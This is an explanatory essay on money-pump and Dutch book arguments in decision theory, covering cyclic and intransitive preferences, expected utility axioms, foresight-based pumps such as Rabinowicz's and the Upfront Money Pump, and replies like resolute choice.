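# Money pumps, intransitive preferences, and whether mistakes belong in the utility function

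## Preferences, utility functions and two kinds of sure loss

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that ends with the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. An agent here is anything that ranks options and acts on the ranking, such as a person or a firm. In the standard example, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it swaps A for C and C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have used money pumps to argue that rational preferences are never circular. Some of them use similar arguments to conclude that a single scale of numbers, called utilities, can represent everything a rational agent prefers. Opponents answer that a sensible agent would foresee the trap, or that an agent can have odd preferences without being confused. The disagreement also affects anyone who infers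 what people want from what they do, because a purchase that leaves the buyer worse off may come from an unusual taste or from a mistake.

### Preferences and choices

A preference is an agent's ranking of options. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the pump, Gustafsson (2022) defines all the preference terms using one relation, that of ranking X at least as high as Y. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y but does not rank Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. If it ranks neither at least as high as the other, it has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. For example, someone may be unable to compare an apple with an orange and yet not call them equally good.

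A gap in someone's preferences looks like indifference from the outside, because in both cases the person prefers neither option. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two. Someone who is indifferent will prefer an option once a penny is added to it, while someone with a gap may still prefer neither.

The discussion below relies on three conditions on preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual formal version applies the same rule to "ranks at least as high as", so it also covers indifference. Preferences are acyclic if no chain of strict preferences, of any length, leads back to its first option. Formal transitivity rules out cycles, but acyclic preferences can still violate it.

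Choices are distinct from preferences. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, considered a man who chooses a over b, then b over c, then c over a, each at a different time. If each choice simply were a preference, each could come from a consistent ranking that lasted only a moment, and nobody could establish how he ranks more than two things. They therefore found it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that characterises someone over a period, with particular choices as evidence for it. That evidence can be misleading, because if the man had changed his mind about a and c after the second choice, his choices would not show that he was irrational.

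Gustafsson holds a similar view, that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X above Y if one were to compare them. This definition also makes completeness less implausible. Nobody has a stored opinion on every pair of options, but a person can be disposed to rank a pair they have never considered, just as a pocket calculator can compute sums it has not stored.

### How a cycle can arise

Gustafsson's main example is a choice between three cups of coffee, A, B and C, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, for health, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and has a sweet tooth, so prefers C to A.

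Each of the three comparisons rests on a reason most people would accept. The preferences form a circle only because the deciding reason shifts from health to taste once the difference in sweetness is large enough to notice.

The example derives from an older one that Luce (1956) used in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* to challenge the standard assumption that indifference is transitive. He objected that people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and a row of 401 cups that runs from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the last. This makes indifference intransitive without creating a cycle of strict preferences. Imperfect discrimination leads to a cycle only when the health-minded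 tie-break is added.

Davidson and colleagues had already considered and rejected a general form of this objection. Someone who regards neighbouring items as equal in value will swap the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the last, treating each exchange as even. That is hard to reconcile with thinking the first item better than the last. Under their condition, a person who thinks the first item better must accept that some pair of neighbours differs in value, whether or not the difference is perceptible.

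### What a utility function represents

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the agent prefers the option with the higher number. If the list of options is finite and the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, one such function scores each option by the number of options on the list that rank no higher than it does.

No such function exists for the coffee drinker. It would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), and therefore u(A) > u(A), which no number satisfies. Rescaling the numbers or measuring the drinker's tastes more finely does not help, since the contradiction comes from the order alone. (Luce's drinker has no utility function of this simple kind either, if indifference is to mean equal numbers: all 401 cups would have to share one number, while the first would need a higher number than the last.)

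A ranking of outcomes is not enough for choices under risk. Davidson and colleagues gave the example of a congressman, Wright, who has a bill for federal aid to schools. With a clause against racial discrimination, the bill has a one in three chance of passing; without the clause, it is practically certain to pass. Wright likes the full bill best, the weakened bill second and defeat least. He cannot decide from this ranking alone whether to keep the clause. If the full bill has a utility of 1 and defeat has a utility of 0, keeping the clause has an expected utility of 1/3, so Wright should keep it only if the weakened bill has a utility below 1/3.

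Expected utility theory extends this to all gambles. A gamble, or prospect, gives each possible outcome some probability. Multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An agent conforms to the theory if there is some function u such that it ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The theorem behind it, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, is that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences over prospects with finitely many outcomes satisfy four axioms:

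- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any p above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

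Someone violates the last of these axioms if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a fifth axiom, reduction, under which a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as a single lottery with the same chances of the final prizes. Gustafsson builds reduction into the notion of a prospect.

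The utilities in the theorem summarise an agent's preferences. They do not measure pleasure, and an agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything. So "this agent maximises utility" is a claim about the pattern of its preferences, and the claim is false if the agent has cyclic preferences over the options in question. Gustafsson tries to show that rationality requires all the axioms, using a money pump for each of the first three and something close to a money pump for continuity. Cyclic preferences are the simplest case and the one philosophers have argued about most.

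### Incoherent beliefs and the Dutch book

Money pump and Dutch book arguments both show how an agent can be led to a sure loss, but they concern different faults. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Dutch book arguments originally concerned degrees of belief.

Suppose someone is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will not. This person would consider 60 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 pence if it rains, because a 60% chance of gaining 40 pence balances a 40% chance of losing 60. The same is true of a ticket that pays 100 pence if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells the person both tickets at that price, the person pays 120 pence, collects 100 pence, and loses 20 pence whether or not it rains.

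A buyer whose degrees of belief in rain and no rain are q and r nets 100 × (1 − q − r) pence, which is a loss whenever q and r add up to more than one. If they add up to less than one, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. At 40% and 40%, he pays 80 pence for the pair and collects 100. The sum must be exactly one to avoid a sure loss, which is also what the probability calculus requires.

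The general result covers all the basic axioms of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if the odds at which someone is willing to bet violate the axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no such set exists if the odds obey the axioms, within limits on which bets are allowed. The converse matters because there would be little point in revising one's beliefs to avoid a sure loss if the revised beliefs were just as exposed to one.

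It is less clear how much a possible loss proves. The person with the 60/60 beliefs can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. If a bookmaker buys the two tickets at 60 pence each instead of selling them, the same beliefs produce a sure gain of 20 pence. The philosopher Alan Hájek has called this the "Czech Book" argument, a parody in which the prospect of a sure gain becomes a reason to violate the axioms. The coffee drinker could be equally lucky. A benefactor might pay the drinker to accept each unwelcome swap, from one lump to two, two to three and three back to one, until the drinker had the original cup and some extra money. So the loss is better taken as a symptom of an underlying fault, which both founders of the argument understood as a kind of inconsistency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the rain example, the buyer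 has priced the two tickets at 120 pence, although together they are certain to pay exactly 100.

Those founders were the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Ramsey made the point only in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and scholars still dispute what he meant to prove by it. De Finetti reached the idea independently a few years later. He identified degrees of belief with betting odds and called them "coherent" if no set of bets at those odds would guarantee a loss for the person who held them.

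### From bets to trades

The money pump applies the same threat of sure loss to preferences. Schwarz introduces it as a kind of multi-stage Dutch book, and the mechanics are similar, but faults in belief and in preference can occur separately. The rain bettor may have impeccable preferences, always wanting more money, and the coffee drinker may have no false or uncertain beliefs. A Dutch book even assumes orderly preferences. Miller (2022) points out in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that the axioms of expected utility supply the standard way to interpret a guaranteed loss.

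The two arguments also differ in timing. The bookmaker can sell both rain tickets at once, while the basic pump needs a series of trades, which gives its victim a chance to think ahead. Both arguments require that the exploiter not have an information advantage, since losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Miller requires that the bookmaker have no evidence that the bettor lacks, and Gustafsson requires that the agent know the entire sequence of offers in advance.

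The money pump first appeared in the 1955 paper by Davidson and colleagues, who credited the example to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A cynical head of department offers Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference outweighs rank. The head lets him move up from assistant to associate for a small bribe, and from associate to full for another $25. The head then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to move him back to assistant, again for a payment.

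The story ends there, before the last payment. The paper's argument instead rests on the claim that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative. Mr. S. has no such choice, since whichever post he takes, there is another he would rather have. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, credits the paper with the first money-pump argument for acyclic preferences. Gustafsson doubts that it was meant as a full money-pump argument, and suggests that the haggling may only illustrate how Mr. S. would regret any choice he made. The term "money pump" came a decade later, in a 1965 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips.

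Davidson and colleagues conceded that Mr. S. may have a good reason for each of his three comparisons, but insisted that people can have good reasons for wrong judgments. The rain bettor's prices conflict with the fact that exactly one of the tickets will pay, while no fact about salaries, titles or sugar contradicts Mr. S. or the coffee drinker in the same way. Perhaps these two simply have strange values, which no utility function over jobs or cups can capture, and they lose money to the pump because of them. Or perhaps they are making a mistake, and at least one of their choices fails to serve what they themselves want.

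## How the money pump works against an agent that plans ahead

Davidson and colleagues end their story just before Mr. S. makes his last payment. Gustafsson completes it, with the same fee for each swap. A professor holds contract A, the full professorship, while B is the associate post and C the assistant post, at the salaries in the original story. Like Mr. S., she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She welcomed every swap, yet she now has her original contract and $60 less. The dean can then start again.

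A single fee, charged on the last swap, would be enough. The professor would then end up with A−, meaning A minus a small payment, although she could have kept A by refusing every swap. Gustafsson calls an option like A− a "souring" of A, because it is just like A except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. That respect need not be money, and it isn't irrational to lose money one doesn't care about.

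In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz splits the traditional argument into the claim that an exploiter can drain money from anyone with cyclic preferences and the claim that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. By then, many philosophers had given up on the argument because they thought the first claim was false.

### What the standard pump takes for granted

The agent must be willing to pay something for what it prefers. If it prefers X to Y, there must be some souring X− that it still prefers to Y. Otherwise it could escape the pump by preferring never to pay.

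The agent needs to be willing to pay at only one point in the cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker would cut down on sugar only if doing so were free, but would pay a penny for a noticeably sweeter cup. An exploiter can start the drinker on three lumps, swap down to two and then to one at no charge, and collect the penny for the return to three. Some agents may care only about things that come in indivisible units, so that no payment is small enough. For them, Gustafsson replaces the payment with a small chance of a loss. The exploiter then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

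The standard pump also requires a short-sighted agent. The professor judges each swap as if it were the last choice she would make, which decision theorists call myopic choice. Considering all the possible results does not necessarily help. A "naive" chooser picks a result worth having and starts toward it without asking whether she will later change course. With cyclic preferences, every option loses to some other, so she needs a special rule to choose. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. This excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the one option that A− beats. A, B and C all survive, so she may aim for B and make two swaps to get it. By then she can no longer have A for free, and she prefers A− to B, so she pays to swap B for A−.

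The agent's preferences must also stay fixed throughout the pump. Several philosophers have objected that she could change them partway. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape, the argument has succeeded, since it was an argument against having them.

The dean's story breaks the rule that the exploiter may not know more than the agent, because the professor doesn't know that the dean has two more offers ready. Rabinowicz's reason for the rule is that a convincing argument must show that the preferences harm the agent by its own standards, given the information it has. So if the exploiter has a plan, the agent must know it. This makes the argument fairer, but it also lets the agent plan ahead.

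### How foresight stops the standard pump

The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986. Someone who sees where a series of trades is heading can refuse to go along with it. Backward induction makes the idea precise. The professor works out what she would do at the last offer, then uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start:

- At the last offer, she would choose between B and A−. She prefers A−, so she would pay.
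- At the middle offer, taking B would therefore lead to A−. Her real choice is between A− and C. She prefers C to A, and so presumably also to A minus a fee, so she would keep C.
- At the opening offer, taking C means ending up with C, while refusing means keeping A. She prefers C, so she takes it.

She swaps once and stops at C, having lost nothing. If the dean charges $20 for the swap, she has made an ordinary purchase, because she prefers C to her old contract even after the fee. A victim of the pump pays and ends up with the contract she started with.

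Rabinowicz shows that the result holds for a standard pump with any number of options and rounds, not just for three contracts. An agent that plans in this way correctly predicts where its first trade will lead, and makes the trade only if it prefers that outcome to what it has. So it never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. Edward McClennen had already argued in 1990 that such an agent escapes the pump, and Rabinowicz had agreed in 1995.

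This reasoning assumes that only the options still ahead matter to a choice. Someone who sticks to an earlier plan regardless would reason differently. The repaired pumps rely on the same assumption, so a defender of cyclic preferences cannot use backward induction to escape the standard pump and then reject the assumption to escape the repaired ones.

### An exploiter who comes back

In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works against an agent who uses backward induction. The standard pump ends as soon as the agent refuses an offer. In his version, which has three rounds, the exploiter repeats any refused offer in the next round. In Gustafsson's simplified version, the agent pays a fee only for the last swap in the cycle.

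Since a refused offer always returns, the professor's final contract depends only on how many swaps she makes:

| Swaps made in three rounds | Final contract |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

She prefers each contract in the table to the one above it. So she will accept whatever the dean offers in the last round, because accepting adds one more swap and no other swap can follow it.

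In the middle round, if she has already swapped A for C, accepting B would lead to A− after three swaps, and refusing would lead to B after two. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts. If she still holds A, accepting C would lead to B, and refusing would lead to C. She prefers B to C, so she accepts in this case too. In the opening round, she can therefore expect A− if she accepts and B if she refuses, so she accepts. She makes all three swaps and pays to get back the contract she started with.

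Rabinowicz proves that this works for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the small payments never reverse the agent's preferences. At every stage, refusing an offer means ending with one fewer swap, and the agent always prefers the result of one more. The pump also works on people whose cycle seems harmless because they could happily choose one option if they saw all of them at once. The dean only offers them two contracts at a time.

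The weak point is an assumption about what the professor expects of herself after a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepts the opening offer, she will behave erratically, turn down B twice and finish with C, but that if she refuses it, she will choose sensibly and finish with B. She prefers B to C, so she refuses, and the pump fails. Her reasoning is consistent, because all the errors she predicts would come after she accepted the offer, and given those predictions, accepting it would itself be an error.

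To rule this out, the agent must trust its own future rationality even in situations that it could reach only by acting irrationally. The game theorist Ken Binmore criticised backward induction on these grounds in 1987. Rabinowicz defended it in 2000 by arguing that, in a short enough problem, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could explain away a lapse as an isolated mistake. That may be so, but it shows only that the agent can rationally keep trusting itself, and the pump works only if rationality requires it to. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz accepted the objection in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). They added that irrational acts might become a habit, in which case neither the agent nor anyone analysing its choices could count on it to act rationally afterwards.

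### Paying at the start

Their replacement, the Upfront Money Pump, puts the payment first. The professor again holds contract A and knows the whole scheme. The dean first offers to leave her with A for a small fee. If she refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the scheme, and refusing all three leaves her with A for free.

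At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, she is choosing between paying the fee, which leaves her with A−, and refusing, which leads to B. She prefers A− to B, so she pays. No contract changes hands, and the professor has paid to stop herself from making swaps that the dean would have offered for free.

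In this pump, every choice that backward induction recommends also ends the game. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems "BI-terminating". They prove by contradiction that in these problems the agent needs to be rational, and to trust its own rationality, only at points it can reach without acting irrationally.

Suppose the professor could rationally refuse both the fee and contract B. She would then still be rational at the last offer and would take C. She would have foreseen this when the dean offered her B, and since she prefers B to C, refusing B would have been irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so she cannot rationally refuse both. Now suppose she could rationally refuse the fee. She would still be rational when the dean offered her B, and she would take it, because she cannot rationally refuse both. Knowing this at the start, she should have paid the fee, because she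 prefers A− to B. So refusing the fee is also irrational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that she still has a rational choice, because paying the fee is clearly reasonable if she expects to end up with B otherwise, as she well might. They also explain why the same proof does not work for the persistent exploiter. It would have to show that accepting the opening offer leads to A−, but if accepting is irrational, we can't tell what the agent would do next.

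The pump also works with longer cycles. With a hundred options, the exploiter first asks for the fee and then offers the other ninety-nine one at a time, in the order of the cycle.

Two other philosophers had tried to do without backward induction. One of them, Tom Dougherty, proposed a "deluxe" pump that gives the agent one unit each of A, B and C and then offers the usual three swaps, with a fee on the last. Each swap improves the agent's holdings whatever happens with the other swaps, so the agent doesn't need to predict its later choices. But the goods must come in units, and the value of an extra unit must not depend on how many the agent already has, so the pump doesn't work for goods like professorships. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the argument also fails if accepting one swap might affect how the agent behaves at the next.

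John Cantwell's pump begins with a choice between three pairs: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. The agent would take the soured option from any pair, and so end up with a worse version of something that another pair contained. However, an agent who starts with A may finish with C−, which she prefers to A, so it is unclear that anyone has exploited her.

A more direct objection to the Upfront Money Pump is that the professor does nothing wrong. To keep A for free, she would have to refuse all three offers, but at the start she cannot make her later self refuse C. Given how she will behave, paying the fee is the best she can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given her preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves. They run in a circle, and that is the only reason she cannot rely on her later self to keep A.

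### How large the loss can be, and what it shows

The fee in the pump so far could be as little as a penny, and one critic objected in 1974 that a money pump might cost its victims almost nothing. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer with a longer version, the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump. The dean first offers to leave the professor with A for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, the dean offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on, lowering the price by one cent after each refusal. The last three offers are A for three cents, B for two and C for one. If she refuses them all, she keeps A for free.

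At the last offer, she would pay a cent for C because she prefers it to A. She would therefore pay two cents for B at the offer before, and three cents for A at the one before that. The same reasoning carries back through about a hundred million offers to the first, so she accepts it and pays over a million dollars for a contract she already had.

This requires that she would pay one cent more for the option she prefers, however much the options cost. Few people would meet that condition, since most could not pay a million dollars for any of the contracts, and someone close to ruin might start to care about every cent. But the argument against cyclic preferences does not depend on the amount, because for both Gustafsson and Schick it is enough that she knowingly pays anything for what she could have kept for free.

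The argument also does not depend on anyone ever meeting such a dean. Gustafsson assumes that if some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational should not be a matter of luck. So he does not claim that people with cyclic preferences lose money in practice, and the rarity of money pumps is no objection to his argument. People who think rationality is about doing well in the situations one is likely to face will find this assumption harder to accept.

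The repaired pumps have been slow to change the debate. Gustafsson (2024) restates the upfront version in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* and says the point has not quite caught on, citing books from 2020 and 2022.

The upfront design also works against preferences that contain no cycle. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, apply it to people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Such a person would rather bet on an urn known to be half red than on an urn of unknown composition, whichever colour wins. Elga and Gustafsson show, under fairly weak assumptions, that this person must sometimes prefer one bet to another while knowing that learning the answer to some question would remove or reverse that preference, whatever the answer is. An exploiter can then charge a small fee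 to let the person keep the preferred bet without first learning the answer. The person pays because they foresee switching to the other bet if they learn it.

All of this supports the claim that an exploiter can take money from agents who plan ahead, but showing that such agents are irrational requires a further argument. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that many objections to this step still need answers, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz set the question aside in their joint paper. Rabinowicz doubted the step when he introduced his new pump in 2000. He thought that someone comparing options in several respects might have good grounds for cyclic preferences, and that a bad result would not by itself remove those grounds.

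### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose the assistant professor's extra $1,000 now exactly makes up for the lower rank. The professor still prefers A to B and B to C, but she is indifferent between A and C, even though transitivity requires her to prefer A.

The Upfront Money Pump fails against her. At the last offer she may take C or keep A. Refusing B could therefore leave her with A, which she prefers to B, or with C, which she likes less than B. It is no longer clear that she would take B, so she has no compelling reason to pay the fee.

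One remedy is to break the tie with a small bonus. In *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the exploiter adds a trinket to any swap about which the victim is indifferent, and gets the trinket back later. Gustafsson instead breaks the tie with a small loss. The professor prefers A− to B if the fee is low enough. Since she is indifferent between A and C, even a small fee on A should make her prefer C. She then prefers B to C, C to A−, and A− to B, which is a strict cycle, so the dean can run the Upfront Money Pump on it.

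Gustafsson criticised this method in a 2010 article because the step from indifference between A and C to a preference for C over A− assumes part of transitivity, and people who reject transitivity may well reject that part too. For example, a traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston. She prefers the free Boston trip to the same trip for $1, but she is also indifferent between the free Austin trip and the $1 Boston trip. Claiming that the dollar must break the tie assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

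Gustafsson answers this case in his later book. If small payments don't break the traveller's indifference, it behaves like a preferential gap, and he has a separate money pump for gaps. Adapted to her case, the pump starts with her holding the Austin trip. The exploiter first offers to end the scheme and leave her with Austin if she pays $1, then offers the same for $2. The third offer is to swap Austin for Boston at no charge, and the fourth is to make the same swap for $1.

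She might accept or refuse the last offer. If she refuses the free Boston trip, she could end up paying $1 for Boston, and she could not get anything she prefers to a free Boston trip. A cautious planner would therefore take it. So at the $2 offer, she is choosing between paying $2 for Austin and going to Boston for free, and she might choose either. If she refuses to pay $1 at the start, she could end up paying $2 for Austin, and she could not get anything she prefers to paying $1 for Austin, so she pays the $1 for a trip she already had.

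The traveller loses money here only if she avoids any option that might turn out worse and cannot turn out better. Gustafsson acknowledges that this caution is less compelling for someone who is sure she would never take the worse option, but he thinks he can answer the worry.

The professor's case allows a weaker assumption about bonuses. Adding a bonus to C must not make it worse than A, but it does not have to break the tie between them. After asking for the fee and offering B, the dean can offer C with a small bonus, and then plain C. If the professor refuses C with the bonus, she might end up with either A or plain C. C with the bonus is at least as good as A and better than plain C, so a cautious professor would take it. If the bonus is small enough, she prefers B to C with the bonus, so she would take B earlier, and therefore pays the fee at the start. The method does not extend to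 someone who strictly prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A, since C with a bonus might then be better than B.

Gustafsson's main alternative, which dates from the 2010 article, uses gambles and covers that case too. Suppose three tickets pay out contracts according to the roll of a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | A | B | C |
| Ticket 2 | B | C | A |
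| Ticket 3 | C | A | B |

The professor prefers ticket 1's prize to ticket 2's if the die shows one to four, and finds them equally good if it shows five or six. Similarly, ticket 2 is better than ticket 3 on some rolls and never worse, and the same is true of ticket 3 compared with ticket 1. By the dominance principle, she should prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in some event that could happen. So she should prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2, ticket 2 to ticket 3 and ticket 3 to ticket 1. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the exploiter can use the Upfront Money Pump with the tickets.

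This avoids the problem with the small bonus, because the traveller can accept dominance without agreeing that a dollar must break her tie. But dominance is a substantial assumption, and Gustafsson notes that it may seem to presuppose part of the independence axiom, which he defends later in the book using transitivity.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the principle but doubts that an exploiter can always apply it. An agent might distrust the die and give one of the events a probability of zero, which can be enough to break the cycle. Its preferences might also depend on the event. Mongin's example is a climber choosing between three mountains for next year without knowing how fit he will be. All three climbs will be equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He prefers the highest mountain to the lowest only if he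 is moderately fit, and even then he is indifferent between each of them and the middle one. Gambles that depend on his fitness therefore produce just one strict preference, and a cycle needs at least three. Mongin argues that using a die instead does not help, because the climber's uncertainty about his fitness remains.

The objection is stronger against an argument that must work for every agent in every situation than against Gustafsson's later version, which needs only one possible situation. If the climber already knew that he would be moderately fit, and trusted the die, the three tickets would give him a strict preference cycle. Mongin could answer that people are never this certain, and that their reported preferences between mountains already average over conditions they are unsure of.

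## Avoiding the loss while keeping the preferences

The professor pays the dean's fee because she predicts her own later choices and concludes that paying now is the best she can do. To infer that her preferences are irrational, one has to assume that she must plan this way, that a small enough fee exists, and that paying it reveals a fault in her. Defenders of cyclic preferences have questioned all three assumptions.

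### Refusing to trade

The simplest way to avoid the loss is to foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade at all, which Dougherty calls the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump*. MacIver suggests a looser policy in *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016): trade freely, but stop as soon as a pattern shows. Because people remember earlier offers, someone whose preferences run in a circle when each pair is considered in isolation might never complete the circle in a real series of trades.

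This policy works against the standard pump. When the dean offers contract A for a fee, the professor recognises it as the contract she gave up two swaps ago and declines. But in the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for the fee before she has any pattern to notice.

Since the professor knows the whole scheme, she could still refuse everything on principle. This becomes hard to justify at the last offer, after she has turned down the fee and contract B. The dean offers to swap A for C at no charge, and then he will leave. She prefers C to A, and no later trick can make her regret taking it. Caution therefore gives her no reason to refuse, so she would have to defend following a policy that goes against her own preference.

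MacIver also distinguishes choosing between two new things from giving up something you already have. People are often reluctant to swap, which MacIver considers reasonable because they know how to live with what they have. Someone might therefore choose C over A if both were new, but refuse to swap A for C. An exploiter who offers swaps will get nothing from this person, but only because the person's preferences about swaps no longer form a cycle. This reluctance doesn't protect the professor, who would gladly swap.

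### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, the defence that philosophers have developed furthest. A resolute agent keeps to its earlier plan even when it would prefer to deviate if it considered only the choice at hand. A resolute professor decides at the start to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A for free. A professor who plans by backward induction ends up with A−. Both prefer A to A−, so the resolute professor seems to do better by their shared standards.

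The money pump argument rules this out with a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The past can still matter through future consequences, such as the guilt the professor would feel or the damage to her reputation if she broke her plan. A contract that she could have had earlier but can no longer get is irrelevant.

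Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works, and he finds six explanations in the literature. In the most direct one, the professor refuses C even though, all things considered, she prefers it. He regards this as irrational, because her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so nothing is left to justify acting against them. She might answer that the plan gets her A, while without it she would have ended up with A−. That was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the last offer, leaving it would get her C, which she prefers to A.

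A defender of resolute choice could object that this reply assumes the last choice should be judged by itself, which is the point in dispute. But the defender then has to explain in what sense the professor prefers C to A if she should take A when only those two contracts are left and nothing else depends on the choice.

Other possible explanations are that adopting the plan makes the professor prefer A to the other contracts, or makes her unable to accept them. But changing her preferences concedes the argument, and it is hard to believe that deciding against a swap takes away the ability to make it. Gustafsson adds that the original problem does not include the option of committing oneself in either way. A different version could include it at a cost, and if the cost is high enough, the professor will not choose it. Real people can perhaps make up their minds without a cost, but his argument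 requires only one possible situation in which the preferences lead to trouble.

The professor might instead value steadfastness for its own sake. Some writers describe this as a second-order preference, separate from her ordinary preferences about contracts. Gustafsson replies that anything she cares about belongs in her overall ranking of outcomes. Her last choice is then between "A, having kept to my plan" and "C, having broken it", and she may prefer the first. But he thinks it is irrational to care about this difference, because her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the last offer, and having adopted it is not in itself a reason to follow it.

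He takes the same view of a preference for avoiding money pumps as such. In the standard pump, the professor can no longer have A for free when she reaches the last offer, so the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. In the upfront version she has lost nothing yet, but she can predict that she won't keep A, so she should treat giving it up as a cost that will be sunk. This reply limits what a person may rationally care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that purely formal versions of decision theory impose no such limits. Many people care about keeping their resolutions, and anyone who finds this reasonable can still argue that a person could avoid the loss while keeping intransitive preferences.

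The mildest form of resolute choice is to follow a plan unless one prefers to leave it. This doesn't help the professor, who prefers to leave the plan at the last offer, but it matters for people with preferential gaps.

Under a related policy, self-regulation, an agent avoids any option that might lead to a result she would reject if she could choose from all the results at once. The professor would reject A− in such a choice, so she refuses to pay the fee. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction behind the Upfront Money Pump still applies to the professor. If she refused, she would take B, and she prefers A− to B.

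He also describes a pump that self-regulation doesn't block. The professor starts with a lottery ticket that gives equal chances of A, B and C. The dean offers to let her keep it for a small fee. If she refuses, he waits for the draw and then offers to swap whichever contract she wins for the one she prefers to it, at about twice the fee. She knows she would accept, so she will pay either the small fee now or about twice as much later, for the same chances of the same contracts. She would reject both results if she could keep the ticket for free, so self-regulation gives her no reason to avoid one rather than the other, and she pays the small fee.

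### Offers that never end

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can trap even people with faultless preferences. Suppose that someone holds A and prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers to add some money to A, then some more, and so on without end. Each offer looks worth taking, because the person can stop at any point and keep the winnings. But anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a little extra, which leaves them with A−.

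Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the person to accept every offer. If it did, the person would predict this at the first offer, see that accepting leads to A− while refusing leaves them with A, and refuse, which contradicts the supposition. A similar argument shows that accepting every offer isn't even permissible, given a cautious rule against any option with a possible outcome worse than every possible outcome of the alternative.

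Always stopping at the first opportunity would also leave the person open to exploitation. An exploiter could begin by offering to end the series immediately for a small fee, and someone who always stopped at once would pay it. Gustafsson only sketches an alternative, in which the person should refuse both the fee and the first increase and leave with A. His reason is that any argument for accepting some of the increases would either support accepting them all or make the stopping point arbitrary.

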